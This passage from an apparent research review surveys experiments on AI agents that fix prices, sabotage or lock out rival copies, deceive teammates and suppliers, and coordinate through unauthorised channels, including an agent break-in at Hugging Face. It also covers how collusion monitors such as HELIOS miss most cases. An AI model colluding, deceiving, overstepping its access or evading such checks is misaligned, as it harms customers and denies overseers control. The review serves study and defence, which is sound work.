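Anthropic then removed all the direct channels. The agents still colluded, using a public board that listed everyone's prices to match one another to the penny. Public price data could let fuel stations coordinate in the same way.

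Competing sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price, so matching prices alone do not prove collusion. Under competition, however, that price would be close to 10. An outside observer would have to compare the matched price with the wholesale price to tell collusion from competition.

### Four models in one market

Most experiments on pricing agents run copies of one program in every shop. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) instead mixed four inexpensive language models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash). The market follows the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues, but with four sellers. Each seller would earn 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05.

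The agents could not communicate, and Lee did not tell them the demand formula. In each round, an agent received a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes it had written, a plan and an insight. Lee prompted the agents to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds.

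In the table, a profit share of 0% means the competitive profit and 100% means the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if its prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Profit share | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
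| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Prices that are too high can also lead to a low profit share. The four GPT sellers' prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level. This hurt customers, and so many of them bought nothing that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

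The high prices depended heavily on the models' opening prices. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 rounds, and then these two models almost stopped changing them. Gemini raised the market's final price level because it opened highest and was still highest when its prices stopped falling.

Threats of retaliation seem to have played a small part. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. CURB, the penalty on reacting to price cuts, would therefore have little retaliation to remove here.

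In four runs, the Gemini sellers never lowered their prices from 3.00. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.90 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 15 times as much, yet the sellers' notes describe a stable cooperative arrangement that nobody had a reason to leave. These runs look more like a failure to experiment than successful collusion, although customers paid more than a cartel would have charged them. A regret audit would flag such prices whether or not the sellers meant to collude.

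### Who collects the profit

When two models shared a market, the model that kept prices up earned less than the one that followed it. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. According to the demand formula, a seller at 1.79 sells 27% more than one at 1.85 and earns about 18% more profit. Gemini could have cut its price to win back customers, but it rarely did once the market had settled.

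Lee found a consistent order across the six pairings, with DeepSeek earning more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Economists call the first part of this pattern price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and its followers sell more by charging slightly less. The followers have the same advantage that a refuser has over a cartel in the Arena.

An authority would find it hard to assign blame, because the firm using Gemini raised prices but gained less than the firms whose software only followed. The exact ranking will probably not last, because Lee tested only one prompt and the cheapest models with little or no reasoning, and developers replace these models every few months.

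### Possible causes

All of Lee's agents had the same instructions and market but behaved very differently, so their behaviour must depend partly on the models themselves, not only on the instruction to maximise profit. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training environment rewards it, and then rationalise it.

Two kinds of training could plausibly contribute to harmful behaviour by agents running shops. Training on simulated businesses rewards whatever raises the agent's bank balance, including forming a cartel if the simulation lets it succeed. Training against agents that try to cheat can teach a model to bargain hard and distrust others. These habits help against dishonest suppliers but may carry over to dealings with honest ones.

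Opus 4.8 partly fits this explanation. It was more honest than its predecessors and much easier to exploit. It sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. A model with less training of these two kinds might well behave this way.

Andon Labs no longer found in Opus 4.8 the deception or power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. Opus 5.5 later rejected cartels but invented quotes to get better prices from suppliers. Collusion and deception can therefore change separately, and a single cause such as tougher business training would not explain both results. A proper test of that training's effect would train two otherwise identical models, one with the business exercises and one without.

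Anthropic emphasises another cause, the tendency of copies of a model to make the same choices in similar situations. For example, in Lee's study, four shops run by copies of Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 every time, which four people would be unlikely to do without consulting each other. However, shops don't have to run the same model to move toward the monopoly profit, because Gemini and Claude together came closer to it than either did alone.

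The models also often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real, and Opus 4.8 used similar arguments to excuse collusion. In a real shop, some of these agents might refuse to fix prices, while others might collude more if only the simulation's penalties had restrained them. The Arena results alone cannot show which effect is larger.

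### Training, instructions and enforcement

Judging by successive models, changing how models are trained is the most promising remedy for explicit cartels. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games, and its successor joined none in four. This shows that a developer can release a model that turns down cartels far more often than the last one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any particular training method, because the models differed in other ways and faced different rivals. Developers would also need to check the prices a model sets, since it can refuse an agreement in writing and still match its rivals' prices.

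Telling agents not to collude seems to be less effective than enforcing the ban from outside. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Lee summarises, tested both approaches on pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices, with 90 runs per condition. External enforcement reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt alone did not. This result fits how Opus 4.8 weighed the risk of punishment in the Arena, where the simulated management never punished anyone.

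### Mixing models and closing channels

Mixing different models in a market does not necessarily make it safer. Lee's mixed markets had an average profit share of 31%, compared with 40% for the single-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market made it much more collusive.

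Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of sellers with models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs with the same model. A competition authority could therefore not rely on a rule that neighbouring shops must use different vendors. It would have to test the particular combination of models.

Removing private messages did not stop the matching in Anthropic's game. Closing the public board as well might stop it, but customers need to see prices to compare them. Removing private messages could also deprive a court of its best evidence, since emails proposing a price floor are about as clear a sign of an agreement as it could get. A regulator may find a message channel with complete records more useful than no channel.

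### Leniency for agents that report a cartel

Competition authorities break up human cartels partly by offering leniency. The first member to report the cartel escapes the fine, or pays much less, while the others pay in full. The scheme works by making the members distrust each other.

Suppose a cartel brings each of two agents an extra profit of 100, and the fine is 300. If the authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel on its own, the expected fine is 30, so staying in the cartel is worth 70. An agent that reports the cartel gives up the 100, and it also pays the fine unless leniency waives it.

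If q is the chance that someone exposes the cartel, staying silent is worth 100 − 300q, which beats reporting only if q is below one third. If each agent believes there is a 30% chance the other will report, the chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, and silence is worth −11. Both agents then do better to report first, even though only their beliefs about each other have changed.

The Arena has parts of such a scheme but has not tested the whole. In one version, agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 thought about the risk that someone would use it. In the July games, they could write to management. But neither arrangement promised immunity to the first cartel member to confess, and management imposed no fines. Opus 5 saw no reason to report Sol, and Sol used its complaint against a rival that had matched a price Sol itself introduced. An authority would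 have to check reports against the message records and prices, or agents could gain by making false accusations.

Using copies of one model may also weaken the race to report. If each copy expects the others to reason as it does and stay silent, q remains at 10% and the cartel survives. Agents from different developers would have more reason to doubt that the others will stay silent, so mixing models might help a leniency scheme even where it does not lower prices by itself. The fine must also affect the agent's decisions. In a simulation, the organisers can subtract it from the balance that determines the score. In a real shop the owner would pay, and the agent would respond only if its instructions or training made it take that cost into account.

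Leniency is better suited to the Arena's cartels than to Lee's markets. An Arena agent that agreed by email to a price floor of $2.15 can confess to the deal and produce the message as proof, whereas a Gemini seller in Lee's markets that opened at 3.00 and then stopped adjusting its price has no deal or message to disclose.

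## Language-model agents working in shared systems

Language-model agents that edit the same files or wait for the same computer can undo, block or approve each other's work without proper checks, whereas rival shops affect each other mainly through prices and messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that few organisations connect their agents on purpose. But assistants working for different employees can interact by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

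As with the shops, most of the evidence on how such agents behave comes from experiments with models that have already been trained.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

In each episode, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a server running a Python program. Each copy had to rewrite the program in a different language and started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

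The copies were in conflict because at most one could finish its job. All the models soon treated the other copies' changes as deliberate interference and sabotaged those copies, for example by locking them out or stopping their programs. Some disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, where one copy won by shutting the others out; passivity, where all but one copy gave up; a truce that all three copies accepted; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

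The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its episodes, one copy locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

Even when the copies reached a truce, the people in charge did not always get what they wanted. In many of the successful episodes, the copies removed their harmful code, explained the clash and asked for a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. In one contest, the copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After these contests, the losing copies abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved.

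Mobile phone networks can have an arbiter between competing programs, but nobody had that role here. Someone who saw all three instructions would have noticed the contradiction immediately, but in a company the instructions might come from three employees who never compare them.

Agents with the same goal can also get in each other's way. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. The groups of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few. Their changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the games were bad.

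### Why copies make the same mistake

Copies of a model differ mainly in their instructions and what they have seen so far. When these are similar, the copies tend to make the same choice, even from thousands of options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name.

The same habit can overload a shared system. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. Asking often takes a single agent very little effort and may get its job in sooner, but when every agent does it, they jam the system for everyone.

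Suppose 20 agents share a system that can handle up to five of them sending requests too often, and each agent has a 5% chance of doing so. If the agents choose independently, six or more will overuse the system, causing it to fail, in about one run in 3,000. If they are exact copies in the same situation, either none or all 20 will overuse it, and it will fail in one run in 20. An average of one agent per run overuses the system in both cases, so testing agents individually would not reveal the difference in risk.

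Using different models only partly prevents agents from making the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

Discussion can also spread a mistake, because language models tend to shift towards what the others seem to think. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

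Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing a system, but notes that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. For the job queue, the owner could limit how often each agent can make requests, without the agents having to agree on anything.

### Training models as subagents

Agents can also cooperate when their owner wants them to work separately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through unintended channels during internal tests and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

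One suggested cause is training models to work as subagents, which do part of a larger job under the direction of another agent, the orchestrator. A model that learns to take orders from an orchestrator might later take them from any agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that OpenAI thinks subagent training played an important part in making the agents defer to one another.

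The public evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents with no tools for teamwork had worked out ways to communicate. Severe cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

Another possible cause of that increase is that training rewarded the communication directly, even without any subagent exercises, because agents that exchange answers can score better. Anderson would find this more worrying, because the agents would then have learned a general strategy for getting results. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, training also aimed to make the model persistent, which could have contributed.

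Test conditions also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into the infrastructure around its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT service's instructions and surrounding software.

Outside investigators have not settled the question. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused mostly on the week of the incident and did not examine earlier events in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and that Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way. Confirming that the training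 is similar would help show how easily it produces the behaviour.

Even if the explanation is right, the remedy involves a trade-off. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson warns that models also should not hold on to their own task so firmly that they fight over it, as the three copies did on Anthropic's server. Scoring agents on their individual contributions could reward them for hiding their work from each other. A developer that changes this training would therefore need to test for both collusion and conflict afterwards.

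### Colosseum and the regret of a team

An observer can look for collusion in a market by comparing prices with the competitive level. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compare a team's actions with its own objective instead. In their simulated tasks, such as dividing up software jobs or transferring hospital patients, the agents first talk and then choose their actions. A known function F scores all their choices together. A coalition S of two or more agents is "Δ-collusive" if

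F(x*) − F(x_S, x₋S) ≥ Δ,

where x* is the best joint choice, x_S is the coalition's choice, and x₋S is the choice of everyone else, which the definition holds fixed. The left side is the team's regret, a measure that auditors can also apply to pricing programs. If nobody knows the best joint choice, the result of a run without collusion can take its place.

Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's own regret, because the team's regret does not show who benefited. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus that of its members.

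Suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of four software jobs. The table shows how many points each would earn. Agents that pick the same job earn nothing.

| | Bug fix | New feature | Manual | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The team does best if C fixes the bug, A writes the manual and B builds the feature, for 9 + 5 + 5 = 19 points. But A and B can each earn one more point if they agree in private that A will fix the bug and B will write the manual. If they then tell C, falsely, that the feature is also taken, C writes the tests. The team scores 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, so its regret is 5. Neither A nor B could have earned more by switching tasks alone, so their regret is zero. C could have earned 4 from the feature instead of 2, so its regret is 2 and the coalition advantage is also 2.

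If C had ignored the lie and built the feature, the team would have scored 16. A and B would still have lost the team 3 points, but C would have no regret and the coalition advantage would be zero. The measure therefore detects the lie but not A and B taking the jobs they wanted. Honest mistakes also cause regret, so neither number is proof of collusion.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 language models by giving two agents in each team a private channel. Some pairs had only ordinary cooperative instructions, while others were told to maximise their joint reward. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares both groups with teams that had no private channel.

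| Instructions to the pair | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperation | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count of 11 is weak evidence that the pattern in the first row is "unprompted collusion", as Nakamura and colleagues describe it. If the channel made no difference, each model's advantage would still move up or down by chance. The probability that at least 11 of the 19 would rise is about one in three, compared with about one in a hundred for at least 15. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, which could have improved their choices even if the channel had not been secret.

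Ratings of a model's messages were a poor guide to its actions. Some agents planned to collude but then often made normal choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage even though their messages looked innocent, so an auditor needs to check both messages and actions.

Overall performance can look normal while a coalition benefits. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage when told to favour themselves, yet the team's regret stayed about as low as in honest teams. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful because they had fewer useful actions. The agent in charge of supplies therefore needs the closest monitoring.

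Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims before acting on them, which would have exposed the lie told to C. But the auditor has to know which agents might be in the coalition before it can calculate the coalition's advantage. The tasks also involved only one round of choices, so they could not show how collusion develops over time.

### Detection from internal activations

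An auditor with access to the models can also examine their activations, the numbers they compute internally before producing an output. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built a system for this called HELIOS. They recorded activations from committees of four agents, some with members secretly told to rig a vote, and trained a simple classifier to tell colluding agents from honest ones. HELIOS combines the four agents' results into one score, for example by taking the highest.

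HELIOS detected collusion almost perfectly in a card game where one agent passed hidden signals to another in ordinary table talk. It did less well on tasks such as sabotaged code reviews. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest runs, the best version caught only 38% of colluding ones. At these rates, an operator monitoring 10 colluding runs and 1,000 honest ones would get about 14 alarms, 10 of them false.

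The colluding agents in these tests all had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried HELIOS on pairs of agents that approved each other's work against the rules without being told to. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of five versions scored 0.73 at separating these rounds from honest ones, and three scored about 0.5. The classifier may have learned to detect signs that agents are following secret orders, which are absent when there are no such orders.

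Reading the agents' explanations would hardly have helped, since another language model found openly collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds in which an agent broke the rule. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. HELIOS also needs a model's activations, which a company normally cannot see when it rents the model from another developer.

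### Collusion after the reward ends

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used the same kind of task to study what ends collusion once it has begun. Two agents each check a piece of code and report whether it has a bug. Each then accepts or rejects the other's report. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's check. But the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and a message holds only 200, so the rule effectively requires the agents to reject everything. Each agent is rewarded for judging the other's work correctly, which usually favours accepting it.

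New agents generally obeyed the rule. After some rounds with the reward, many pairs began to accept each other's summaries. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 such pairs after their second joint acceptance, then restarted each pair several times with different changes. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
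|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty and a warning for breaking the rule | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward ends, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward ends, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ending the reward was not enough to stop the collusion, although pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. The penalty and warning had a large effect only on GPT-6-Luna.

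Once the reward had ended, replacing one agent appeared to stop the collusion because the new agent never accepted, but its partner still accepted 73%, 99% or 56% of the time, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often returned within five rounds. For Gemini, this happened in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced agent and in 4 of 15 with two new ones. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the new agent was a different company's model.

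The language-model agents had learned that a summary was good enough, a lesson they could apply with any partner, whereas the simulated Q-learning sellers' high prices depended on one particular partner. The agents kept this lesson in their record of past rounds, so wiping the whole record removed it. Deleting only the messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually left enough behind for collusion to continue.

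Fixing the message limit was the most reliable remedy that left the agents' memories intact. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and then planted faulty work. The experienced agents accepted it in 2 of 135 cases, about as rarely as agents without memories did.

That result also makes it unclear how far this was collusion in the usual sense. The agents defeated the check, but accepting summaries was a fairly sensible response to a rule they could not satisfy. A price cartel forms because it is profitable, and there is no broken message channel to repair. Cahyono's two market experiments gave no usable result because new agents did not start out competing. The main experiment included only pairs that began to collude within ten rounds, and slower pairs might have stopped more easily.

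### Controls inside and between organisations

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can impose them. In the simplest case, one organisation governs all the agents. Several organisations can also share a system under agreed rules, as on an online marketplace. On the open internet, agents may meet with no common authority. They offer a range of controls for organisations to weigh against their costs and risks, but do not test them. The experiments above suggest where a few of these controls would help.

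One safeguard is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In Cahyono's task, a required field for the complete log would have revealed at once that the message channel was too small. Structured handoffs would have done little for the three copies on Anthropic's server, which were not handing work to each other and needed narrower permissions. Reid and colleagues recommend borrowing a rule from human organisations, that nobody should both start and approve an important action. Under that rule, each copy could have proposed a new version of the program, but someone else would have had to install it.

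Reid and colleagues also recommend using different models where agents vote or check each other's work. This should make identical mistakes less common, although the 60% agreement on wrong answers limits the benefit. Using different models protects less well against collusion, which returned with other companies' models as long as the reward continued. Anderson recommends model diversity particularly for monitors, which should ideally come from a different model family than the agents they watch.

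The organisation can also save the state of a long task regularly, so that it can return to the last good version. Cahyono's results suggest that the saved version has to predate the collusion and that the reset must cover everything the agents remember. The organisation would also have to fix the cause before restarting, or the agents could learn the same behaviour again.

Human review is too slow for some failures. A person can't assess 30 requests a second, so the job queue would need an automatic limit.

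An organisation can also be wrong about which agents it governs. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer uses an AI agent to contact a company's help desk, an outside agent joins the system. The company cannot wipe that agent's memory, read its activations or see its private messages. It can still check the agent's claims against company records and restrict what the agent's requests can do.
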